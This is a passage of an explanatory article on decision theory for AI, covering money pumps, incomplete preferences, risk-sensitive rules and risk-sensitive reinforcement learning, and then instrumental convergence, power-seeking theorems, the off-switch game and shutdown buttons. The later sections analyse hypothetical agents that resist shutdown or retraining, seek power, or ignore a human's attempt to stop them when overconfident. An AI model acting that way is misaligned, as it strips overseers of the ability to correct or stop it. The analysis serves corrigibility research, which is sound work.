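Yudkowsky replied that an exploiter could swap incomparable goods in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, since the agent wouldn't object. An agent that follows Thornley's policy does object when the swap would leave it with something worse than what it gave up. Yudkowsky added that an agent is also dominated if it passes up free money. But Gustafsson describes a case in which even an agent with ordinary preferences must pass up a sure gain. The agent receives an endless series of offers, each of which adds to its money,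 but if it never stops accepting them, it has to give everything back and pay a penalty. Whenever it stops, it could have had more by accepting one more offer. Gustafsson therefore treats paying for something one could have kept for free as a sign of irrationality, but not passing up a gain. His case needs infinitely many offers, though, so it doesn't excuse an agent that ignores free money in ordinary situations.

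### A pump that forces the agent's hand

Gustafsson tries to close the gap with a pump that uses slightly worse versions of each loss and leaves the agent no acceptable way to escape. The agent again starts with the plan that loses 59 minutes, and the vendor makes the next offer after each refusal.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Loses 21 addresses | Loses 59 minutes | Either |
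| Third | Loses 20 addresses | Loses 21 addresses or 59 minutes | Accepts |
| Second | Loses 61 minutes | Loses 20 addresses | Either |
| First | Loses 60 minutes | Loses 61 minutes or 20 addresses | Accepts |

The agent accepts the first offer and loses 60 minutes, although it could have lost 59 by refusing everything. At the first and third offers, it follows a rule of precaution: it accepts an offer if refusing could lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. For example, refusing the third offer might mean losing 21 addresses, which is worse than losing 20. It might also mean losing 59 minutes, but the agent doesn't consider that better than losing 20 addresses.

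The rule is easy to doubt because the agent controls what happens at the fourth offer, so if it is sure it would keep the 59-minute plan, it has nothing to guard against. Gustafsson defends the rule by returning to the two-step pump. Swapping A for B and then B for A− is irrational as a whole. The second swap is acceptable on its own, since A is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so the first swap must be the mistake. Gustafsson also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent later does, so the first swap is a mistake even if the agent would have kept B.

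Suppose someone can't compare an apple with a banana. One critic notes in a comment on Thornley's post that the precaution rule would require this person to choose the banana over an apple that comes with a tiny chance of turning into a slightly worse banana. This would make sense if the apple and the banana were exactly equal, because the tiny risk would break the tie, but there is no tie to break if they are incomparable.

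Without separability, an agent may take into account the options it turned down, so the second swap in the two-step pump is the mistake and the defence of precaution fails. Gustafsson considers an agent that follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it, and he finds it hard to see what would be irrational about departing when it has no preference either way. But Thornley only needs an agent that does keep to its plan, whether or not rationality requires it to. To predict that advanced AI will have complete preferences, one would have to assume that past options never affect such systems' choices. A designer could make that assumption false with a few lines of code that record rejected options, and a trained system might learn to do something similar.

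### Whether gaps close over time

Thornley's policy makes an agent's choices depend on its earlier choices, so an observer may find it harder to tell whether the agent's preferences still have gaps. Suppose the server's agent chooses to lose 59 minutes of orders rather than 20 addresses. The policy then stops it from choosing to lose 21 addresses later in the same series, as though it preferred losing the 59 minutes of orders to losing 21 addresses. One critic argued that after enough decisions the agent would look just like one with complete preferences. Another argued that only this resemblance matters, because decision theory concerns behaviour and not what happens inside the agent.

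Thornley concedes that after a wide enough range of decisions, the agent must act as if its preferences were complete. But its first choice doesn't settle whether it would rather lose 59 minutes or 19 addresses, and the remaining gaps might take a very long time to close, or might never close. The policy also has a drawback, since the agent has to remember what it turned down.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to close them itself. By committing to a more complete set of preferences, it could do better even by its original ones. (Wentworth had argued four years earlier that such gaps need not lead to dominated strategies.)

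Suppose an agent refuses any swap that even one of its utility functions ranks lower. It holds the plan that loses 59 minutes and can swap it for the plan that loses 20 addresses, then swap that for one that loses only 50 minutes. The second utility function ranks the first swap lower, so the agent refuses it and loses 59 minutes, even though both functions rank committing to both swaps higher. In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that the problem is the agent's rule for refusing swaps, not the gaps in its preferences. An agent that compared whole plans would see that losing 50 minutes is better than losing 59, without ranking minutes against addresses.

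The case for closing gaps in the agent's preferences is stronger when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss will determine what the agent can do about tonight's losses. If it lands heads, the agent can save one address by losing 10 more minutes of orders. If it lands tails, the agent can save two addresses for the same loss. Each exchange raises utility under some of the agent's utility functions and lowers it under others, so the agent could accept or refuse either one, which gives it four possible plans.

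| Plan | Addresses saved, on average | Extra minutes lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Never accept | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only on heads | 0.5 | 5 |
| Accept only on tails | 1 | 5 |
| Always accept | 1.5 | 10 |

Accepting only on heads is dominated, because accepting only on tails saves more addresses for the same average loss of orders. An agent that settles each gap arbitrarily when it comes up could still follow the dominated plan. Thornley's policy wouldn't prevent this, since the agent never turns down the better exchange if the coin lands heads. Each of the other three plans fits a fixed exchange rate, with an address worth less than 5 minutes, between 5 and 10, or more than 10. So to avoid domination, the agent has to act as though it had some fixed exchange rate throughout the plan.

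*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) presents theorems about agents with incomplete preferences and rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that such preferences make agents play dominated strategies. In the coin example, an agent can rule out the dominated plan before the toss, pick any of the other three and stick to it. A critic replied that an approach like Petersen's seems to settle all the open preferences at the start instead of leaving them open.

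Both sides are partly right. Once the agent picks the plan of accepting only on tails, its choices within that plan look like those of an expected-utility maximiser that values an address at between 5 and 10 minutes. But the agent still has gaps in its preferences between plans. If the plan of always accepting became slightly better, so that the agent lost 9.9 extra minutes on average instead of 10, that might not settle which plan it picks. We still can't predict its choice of plan from its preferences, even if everything it does afterwards fits a single utility function. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the agent plans. A plan for one evening doesn't fix how many minutes the agent will trade for an address the next day, but a plan for the system's whole lifetime could fix nearly all of its later behaviour.

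### Whether training would remove the inconsistency

Gustafsson's conclusion is about rationality. He assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He also says that his argument is not meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. A prediction about AI requires further evidence that the losses would actually occur, and that training or the system itself would then remove their cause.

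The case that training removes cyclic preferences is fairly good for cycles that come up often. A coding assistant that keeps switching between three libraries will finish fewer tasks, and training that rewards finished tasks will discourage the switching. But training could instead teach the assistant never to return to a library it has dropped, which would stop the loss without changing the underlying preferences. A very capable system might also foresee money pumps and avoid them, so that its remaining inconsistencies cause only small losses compared with what it gains elsewhere.

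One commenter on Thornley's post points out that assigning a consistent value to everything takes a lot of effort, and that shortcuts may give better results overall. This is the same trade-off as in bounded optimality.

Training is less likely to remove gaps in an agent's preferences than cycles, because gaps cause no loss for training to penalise if the agent avoids dominated plans. Commenters have suggested that capable systems might acquire gaps by copying the incomplete preferences of the people whose behaviour they learned from, or by skipping comparisons that take too much computation. They have also suggested that designers could train a system to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, so that it kept the default whichever alternative it was offered.

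Habryka considers Completeness a reasonable assumption and has asked for a concrete example of a highly capable, economically useful system that has incomplete preferences without seeming foolish. Another commenter expects an advanced system to think harder about any important choice until it finds one option better. Apart from exploitation, ordinary training may also favour complete preferences, because a reward that gives every result a single number ranks all results, and a system that learned to maximise it would learn that ranking.

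Any such prediction must also specify what the system cares about. Thornley describes an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. An observer can't tell from these payments whether the agent cares about the flavours or the sequence of trades. If it cares about the flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to change, but if it cares about the sequence, it may be getting exactly what it wants.

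Thornley has become less sure that an advanced AI would know its future trades in advance. Without that knowledge, some intransitive preferences look more costly. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, pay a penny to swap C for B, and pay another penny to swap B for A. It would then have A but be two pennies poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. Thornley says this may be a reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences, though he cites opposing considerations from the philosopher Adam Bales. He still sees no comparable reason to expect complete preferences, and he has proposed deliberately giving AI systems gaps so that they accept shutdown.

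## Rules for risk that abandon expected utility

Money pumps can also exploit agents whose preferences are complete and free of cycles, if those preferences violate Independence. People often violate this axiom on purpose. In a case devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Under expected utility, if nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 11% of the utility of $1 million is more than 10% of the utility of $5 million, and the second implies that it is less.

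Engineers may want a machine to be similarly cautious, and several rules would make it so. In the update example, postponing still scores 70 under each of the following rules and installing scores less, so the agent postpones.

| Rule | Value of an action | Value of installing | Axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Utility of the worst possible outcome | 0 | Independence and Continuity |
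| Risk-weighted expected utility, with r(*p*) = *p*² | Average with extra weight on worse outcomes | 64 | Independence |
| Conditional value at risk, worst half | Average over the worst 50% of cases | 60 | Independence |
| Maximin over a set of probabilities, fault chance 10–40% | Lowest expected utility under any probability in the set | 60 | Sure-thing principle |

### How the rules work

Maximin scores an action by the minimum of U(*o*) over all outcomes *o* with positive probability. It violates Independence because two actions with the same worst outcome get the same score, however else they differ. If a power cut may kill the server whatever the agent does, installing and postponing both score 0.

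Lara Buchak's rule is less extreme. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, treats utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk as three separate parts of a rational decision. Order an action's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. Then

REU(*a*) = u₁ + Σ r(Pᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*,

where r never decreases, r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The agent counts the worst outcome in full, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting it. If r(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(*p*) = *p*², installing scores 0 + 0.8² × 100 = 64.

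With squaring, an action's score is the average of the worse of two independent tries. The staged rollout, with its 50% chance of 100, 40% chance of 70 and 10% chance of 0, scores 0.9² × 70 + 0.5² × 30 = 64.2. Buchak's rule with this r ranks postponing first, the rollout second and installing last, which reverses expected utility's order. The rule also fits Allais's case. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the certain million scores 1 and the first lottery 0.9901, while the chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the chance of $1 million 0.0121.

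*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average result in the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 1/2, the worst cases for installing are the 20% with a fault and 30% without one, so installing scores (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 100)/0.5 = 60. The agent installs only if α is above 2/3. The rule is the same as expected utility when α = 1, and it approaches maximin as α approaches 0. CVaR is the special case of Buchak's formula in which r stays at 0 until *p* reaches 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1.

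The remaining rule deals with unknown odds. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if it matches the color of a ball drawn at random. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice requires black to have a probability below 1/3, and the second requires one above 1/3. The choices violate the sure-thing principle because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

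Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) axiomatised a rule that allows these choices. The agent keeps a set *Q* of probability functions and scores an action by

min EU_P(*a*), over all P in *Q*.

If *Q* contains every possible mix of balls, the minimum expected payout is about $33 for red and $0 for black, and about $67 for "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow". Choosing the bet with the higher minimum in each pair matches what most people choose. When the odds are known, *Q* has one member and the agent maximises expected utility as usual.

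Judging options by the least favourable probabilities can be too pessimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility describes a compromise that averages an option's minimum expected utility with its expected utility on the agent's best estimate of the probabilities, weighted by the agent's confidence in that estimate. Installing scores 80 on the best estimate and 60 at worst, so the server's agent would install if its confidence were above 50%.

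### Paying to keep a plan

Suppose the agent uses Buchak's rule with r(*p*) = *p*², and the operator tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets a utility of 100. If it lands tails, the agent faces the usual choice about the update.

| Plan | Score before the toss | Score once tails has come up |
|---|---|---|
| Install on tails | 0.9² × 100 = 81 | 64 |
| Postpone on tails | 70 + 0.5² × 30 = 77.5 | 70 |

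Before the toss, the agent prefers to install if the coin lands tails, but after tails it prefers to postpone. This violates Independence, since both plans have the same result on heads. The preference reverses because squaring gives the least weight to the best part of the range of results. Before the toss, the 100 on heads takes up that part, so a sound installation on tails counts for more than its probability. After tails, a sound installation is the best result and counts for less than its probability.

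An agent that foresees its own choice knows that keeping its options open is worth only 77.5, so it will give up as much as 3.5 to lock in installation. It then ends up with less than if it had refused the lock and installed anyway, however the coin lands and whether or not the update is faulty. The Independence pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* has this structure and, unlike Gustafsson's argument for the full axiom, does not assume Completeness.

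The agent also has a reason to avoid free information, contrary to Good's theorem. It would rather choose now than wait until it has seen the coin.

The rule for unknown odds can cost an agent more. Suppose an agent that values every dollar equally will get an Ellsberg ticket on "red or yellow" if a coin lands heads, and one on black if it lands tails. After the toss, a seller will offer to swap the first ticket for one on "black or yellow", or the second for one on red, for $30. Either swap raises the minimum expected payout by about $33, so the agent would accept. But before the toss, the agent's chance of winning $100 is 50% with or without the swaps, whatever the ball's colour. If it foresees the offer, it would therefore pay up to $30 before the toss to keep the seller away. Gustafsson uses a money pump of this kind to argue against both Allais's and Ellsberg's preferences.

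### Why a curved utility function avoids the cost

Ordinary risk aversion can make the agent just as reluctant to install without creating this problem. Suppose 0, 70 and 100 are amounts of money and utility is the square root of money. The agent then postpones, because installing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and postponing has a utility of √70, or about 8.37. Before the toss, planning to install on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, and planning to postpone has one of about 9.18. Heads adds 5 to both plans, so the toss halves the difference between them but can't reverse it, and the agent would never pay for a lock.

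A curved utility function can't express every kind of caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who can't tolerate a second cup of coffee with someone who would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting one. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two, but only the person who can't tolerate a second cup values it less than the first. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that, under expected utility, modest caution about small gambles implies absurd caution about large ones. An expected-utility maximiser that would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. If a company relies on curvature alone to make its purchasing agent careful with small orders, the agent may therefore be useless for large ones.

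### Defending the cautious agent

A resolute agent would install on tails, as it planned, and pay nothing. Defenders of resolute choice argue that adopting the plan improved the agent's prospects, but Gustafsson replies that this reason no longer applies once tails has come up, because the agent then prefers to postpone. As with cyclic preferences, a designer can avoid this objection by writing the plan into the program.

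The designer could also have the agent evaluate whole policies once, at the start, and never re-evaluate them, but it is hard to decide when the start is. An agent launched just before the toss would install on tails, while an identical agent launched just after it would postpone. The agent also becomes less cautious as its policy covers more decisions. If it faces five or more updates with independent faults, and its utilities add up across updates, it prefers always installing to always postponing. With 100 updates, it values always installing at about 7,774 and always postponing at 7,000. The good and bad results largely cancel out, so over a long series of small risks the agent behaves much like an expected-utility maximiser. Its caution then matters mainly for large risks and for faults that would affect many updates together.

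Another defence is that paying for the lock isn't irrational. The agent correctly predicts what it will do and makes the best of it, like someone who pays to have a voucher locked away. Gustafsson can accept that the payment is sensible, because he objects to the preferences that made it necessary. The agent could follow the plan for free if its own later preference didn't stop it. Still, someone who thinks this attitude to risk is reasonable may find an occasional fee acceptable. Designers can weigh the fees against the benefits of caution by estimating how often such situations arise and how much harm the caution prevents.

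Defenders of expected utility can also try to account for the cautious preferences within their own theory. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. One way is to redescribe outcomes, so that getting nothing after turning down a certain million becomes "nothing, with regret". This is plausible for a person who would feel the regret, but it raises the same difficulty as Maurice's circular holiday preferences, because any behaviour fits the theory if outcomes can be redescribed freely enough. The disagreement is narrower than it may appear, since Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preferences and denies only that it is necessary, as Ahmed notes in his review, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*.

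### Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, designers use these rules when a policy with good average results could still sometimes lead to disaster. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives the example of finding a path to an organ for surgery, where a short route may pass too close to an artery. *Robust* reinforcement learning applies maximin over a set of probabilities. The designer specifies a range of possible transition probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable ones.

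CVaR belongs to both approaches, because averaging over the worst fraction α of cases gives the same answer as letting an adversary multiply the probability of any case by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. With α = 0.5, the adversary can double the chance of a fault from 20% to 40%, which gives the same 60 for installing.

CVaR is also time-inconsistent. Before the coin toss, with α = 0.5, installing on tails scores (0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 100)/0.5 = 80 and postponing on tails scores 70. After tails, installing scores 60 and postponing scores 70. A program that recalculates CVaR at every step will therefore plan to install on tails, then postpone when tails comes up.

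One remedy uses another formula for CVaR:

CVaR = max [η − E(max(η − Z, 0))/α], over all thresholds η,

where Z is the total reward. Once η is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average amount by which Z falls short of it, which it can do with ordinary dynamic programming. The best threshold for the coin problem is 100. On tails, installing leaves an average shortfall of 20 and postponing leaves 30, so an agent that remembers the threshold installs as planned. An agent that started afresh on tails would choose a threshold of 70 and postpone.

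*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this method and adds a threshold to the state that falls as rewards come in. Storing the threshold makes the program resolute, but planning takes a lot of computation because the threshold can take infinitely many values. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reformulates the problem exactly and proves that its algorithms converge, but it tests them only on problems small enough to list in a table.

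A popular alternative was to store the current risk level α, a number between 0 and 1, and adjust it after each step. Hau and colleagues found in 2023 that this method can return a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand traced the failure to conflicting requirements on how the agent divides its risk level among possible next states. They constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level that matters.

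Designers can instead apply CVaR one step at a time, working backwards. On tails the agent postpones and takes 70, so before the toss it values an even chance of 100 or 70 at 70. It never changes its mind, but it gives up the plan whose final result has a CVaR of 80. In *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, Zhang and Godin (2026) found a similar trade-off when they trained agents to offset the risk of a one-year financial option by trading every day. Minimising CVaR of the final result worked best for that result, but the remaining risk grew as the end date approached. The step-by-step version had lower risk over shorter horizons, and its risk fell steadily.

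Developers can also apply CVaR to language models. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model whose users can set α when they run it. They compared it with models trained at a single risk level, using an automated measure of harmfulness on which higher scores mean less harm.

| Model | Average over worst 20% of responses | Average over worst 80% |
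|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Concentrating on the worst 10% made the worst responses much safer and did not lower the broader average. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, it raised the score for the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score for the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. The standard deviation between training runs was about 0.25, so that drop may be noise. The model had only 70 million parameters, and a model trained against an automated score may learn to raise its score without improving its responses. The method treats a whole response as one action, so these results don't show how well it would control risk over a long series of actions.

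### Tiny chances of vast gains

Strict expected-utility maximisation can also be too reckless. Suppose a stranger promises the server's agent a result with a utility of 10¹⁵ if it installs a suspicious package, and the agent gives the promise a probability of 10⁻¹². The promise alone adds 1,000 to the expected utility of installing the package, so the agent accepts, although it will almost certainly lose the server. If the agent were more sceptical, the stranger could promise more. Infinite expected utilities cause another problem. If the St. Petersburg lottery (the one that led Bernoulli to average logarithms) pays its prizes in utility, its expected utility is infinite. A version that pays 1 more in every case is plainly better but has the same infinite expected utility.

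Bounding utility solves both problems. With a ceiling of 1,000, the stranger's promise adds at most a billionth to the expected utility of installing the package. But a bound makes an agent extremely cautious when its utility is near the ceiling. An agent whose present situation is worth 990 would refuse any gamble with more than a 1% chance of 0, however large the gain otherwise. The designer also has to choose the ceiling, and decisions with very large stakes will depend on that choice.

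An agent can ignore probabilities below some threshold, an idea that goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli. This avoids a ceiling on utility but lets small risks accumulate. An agent that ignores a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster in each of ten million independent decisions has about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. It may also ignore a serious risk if its world model divides that risk into possibilities that each fall below the threshold.

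Risk-weighting gives only limited protection. With r(*p*) = *p*², the stranger's promise is worth only about a billionth, but a promise of 10²⁷ would be worth 1,000 again. CVaR with α = 0.5 ignores gains confined to the best half of cases, so no such promise could tempt the agent. But it doubles the weight of a tiny chance of an enormous loss, so the agent is more vulnerable to threats than an expected-utility maximiser.

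## What consistency does and does not imply about an AI's behaviour

Some people argue that advanced AI will be dangerous because a consistent agent maximises expected utility, and an agent that does so will gather resources and resist shutdown. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects to the second step. Every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing only that an agent maximises one does not help an observer predict what it will do.

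### The twitching robot

Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches in a fixed pattern, whatever happens around it, until its battery runs out. Write *h* for everything that has happened so far and *a* for the robot's next action, and give each step this utility:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* fits the pattern and the robot has never departed from it, and 0 otherwise.

The robot scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less, so it is a perfect maximiser. Without the condition about never departing from the pattern, the robot could do better by skipping one twitch to plug itself in and then scoring 1 for thousands of further steps. An agent that wanted to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply, but this robot has none. Both maximise a utility function, so the difference must come from what their utilities depend on.

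The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow this utility function because outcomes can be whole histories. Splitting outcomes finely enough made Maurice's circular holiday preferences consistent in a similar way. Shah accepts that people may well build AI systems that pursue goals, but he argues that predicting this requires evidence about how people build and train the systems, which the theorems don't provide.

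### What restores the predictions

We can make predictions about a consistent agent's behaviour if its utility can depend only on certain things, such as how much money it has at the end. An agent that pays to trade in a circle then loses money, and a robot that twitches until its battery dies is probably passing up something better. But requiring utility to depend only on the final state would be too strict, since a server's operators may reasonably care whether a human approved an update as well as whether it works.

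Training may impose a looser version of the restriction. Rewards for finished tasks discourage pointless steps, such as the coding assistant's repeated switching between libraries, so training is unlikely to produce an agent that prefers one particular sequence of such steps. An arbitrary preference over histories would also take far too much memory to store. Both points make agents that care about results more likely, but they are claims about training and computers and don't follow from the axioms.

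Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes two further replies to Shah. First, consistency could make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. Second, an agent's preferences may conflict even if an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. She compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple agree.

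In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. Some utility function ranks this sequence of purchases highest. But if the assistant prefers better memberships and lower prices, and just weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

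Grace expects an agent that removes such conflicts in its preferences to behave much as it did before, but with less waste. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue ones, it might settle on 12. It is unlikely to start wanting to perform an exact series of twitches. She concludes that consistency, by reducing waste, tends to make agents pursue goals more effectively.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), also written mainly by Grace, says this pressure requires an agent that can detect the inconsistency, has enough at stake to prioritise it, wants to avoid the loss, and can change its own preferences. Developers could also make the change themselves. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and Grace points out that people still choose inconsistently in Allais's case. The reward for finishing tasks probably pushes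 AI systems towards pursuing goals more strongly than any pressure to be consistent does.

### Resources, survival and goal preservation

Omohundro argued that an agent with almost any goal would find it useful to acquire resources, keep running and keep its goal. He assumed that the agent has goals, so the twitching robot is not a counterexample.

Suppose an agent's utility is the server's discounted earnings, which in the earlier example came to 100 for a healthy server. If shutting down the agent also ends the earnings, the agent would give up any utility below 100 to prevent the shutdown. Now suppose the operators plan to retrain the agent to save electricity, and the retrained agent would leave the server degraded permanently. That future is worth only 40 by the agent's current utilities, so the agent has a reason to resist retraining.

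*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim about goal preservation. It argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about which agents are irrational. But a program that scores actions with its current utilities will still resist a change to its goal, because before the change it scores resisting at 100 and accepting at 40.

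Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three easily confused claims: that power would help with most goals, that most agents would pursue it, and that most agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The agent in the server example resists shutdown only because its utility function includes nothing but earnings.

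### What the theorems about power prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the claim about survival into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)],

where V\*(*s*) is the highest discounted total the agent can get from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front turns a total into a reward per step.

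Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or keep running and then settle permanently into one of three jobs. Shutdown and the three jobs receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a random order. Shutdown has a power of 2.5, the average reward. The state in which the agent is about to pick a job has a power of 3.75, because the best job is worth 4 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. The agent does best to keep running in 18 of the 24 possible orders.

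Turner and colleagues proved a general version for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Suppose two actions each lead to a region that the agent can't reach in any other way. If the first region contains a relabelled copy of everything the second action makes possible, then the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. The theorem assumes the agent follows an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes that assumption and covers any way of choosing that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes.

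Neither result shows that a particular agent will avoid shutdown, because an agent has one reward function and doesn't act on rearrangements of it. Thorstad illustrates the problem with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In the example above, designers could replace the single shutdown state with nine idle states, such as nine ways of counting sheep. The best of the 12 rewards would then fall on an idle state in 75% of rearrangements, and those would favour idling. If a sensible agent would see little difference between the nine states, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want.

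Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the approach to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that gives the right behaviour in the states the agent visited. Suppose the agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or go to any of ten unvisited states that it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of the ten states produces a reward function that doesn't, provided the agent is patient enough. There are ten such swaps for each reward function that favours shutdown, so at most one in eleven of the reward functions favours it.

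The argument depends mostly on the equal-likelihood assumption, which is implausible for current systems. Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Training on many shutdown requests should likewise affect how a model responds to a new one.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also considers an agent with randomly selected desires, but finds a weaker pattern. If the agent is rational, it is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or keep more options open. Acquiring resources is not among these tendencies. Disempowering humanity might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to deal with.

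Critics questioned Gallow's choice of comparison. Under his assumptions, an agent with randomly chosen desires is as likely to favour a million small changes to the world as one improvement in technology followed by 999,999 larger changes. One commenter argued that the useful comparison is between *all* plans that include the improvement and all plans that don't. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a discussion of his draft, Gallow replied that critics should object instead to his probability distribution over desires, and asked which distribution they would use. The theorems don't determine the right distribution, because it depends on how people train AI systems.

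### The off-switch game

An expected-utility maximiser can also have a reason to allow shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot that is designed to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

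Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a utility of 0. If the human knows the action's value and always decides correctly, she allows it only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs at rate *e*, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones. Deferring is then worth

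0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

| Robot's choice | Human never errs | Human errs 20% of the time | Human errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Defer | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring is no longer better than acting once the human's error rate *e* reaches 0.4, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts on its own judgement. With these symmetrical stakes, the threshold equals the robot's own chance of error whenever it thinks the action is more likely good than bad. If the probability that the action is good is *p*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so the robot should defer only if *e* is below 1 − *p*. Like the test of the update, the human's decision is valuable only because it could change what the agent does.

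The robot has less incentive to defer as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure, it has an expected utility of 9.8 from acting, but only 9.4 from deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time. This is harmless if the confidence is justified. But if the possibilities it considers don't include what the human really wants, the robot may become confident in something false and then ignore her attempt to stop it. The incentive to defer also depends on the robot caring about what the human wants, because otherwise her decision gives it no useful information.

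*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance that designers have to strike. A robot that is too certain has little reason to defer to a fallible human, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking for permission and isn't much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a model where the robot estimates the human's utilities from what she tells it. If the human has limited rationality, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

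### Balancing a shutdown button

Designers may want an agent to accept shutdown even if it has learned the wrong goal. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out four conditions for such an agent. It should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

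It is hard to write a utility function that makes an agent leave its shutdown button alone. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 100 from running, and its designers choose the utility of being shut down. The agent can block the button, press it itself, or leave it alone, in which case there is a 10% chance that somebody will press it.

| Utility of shutdown | Block the button | Leave it alone | Press it |
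|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 100 | 102 | 120 |

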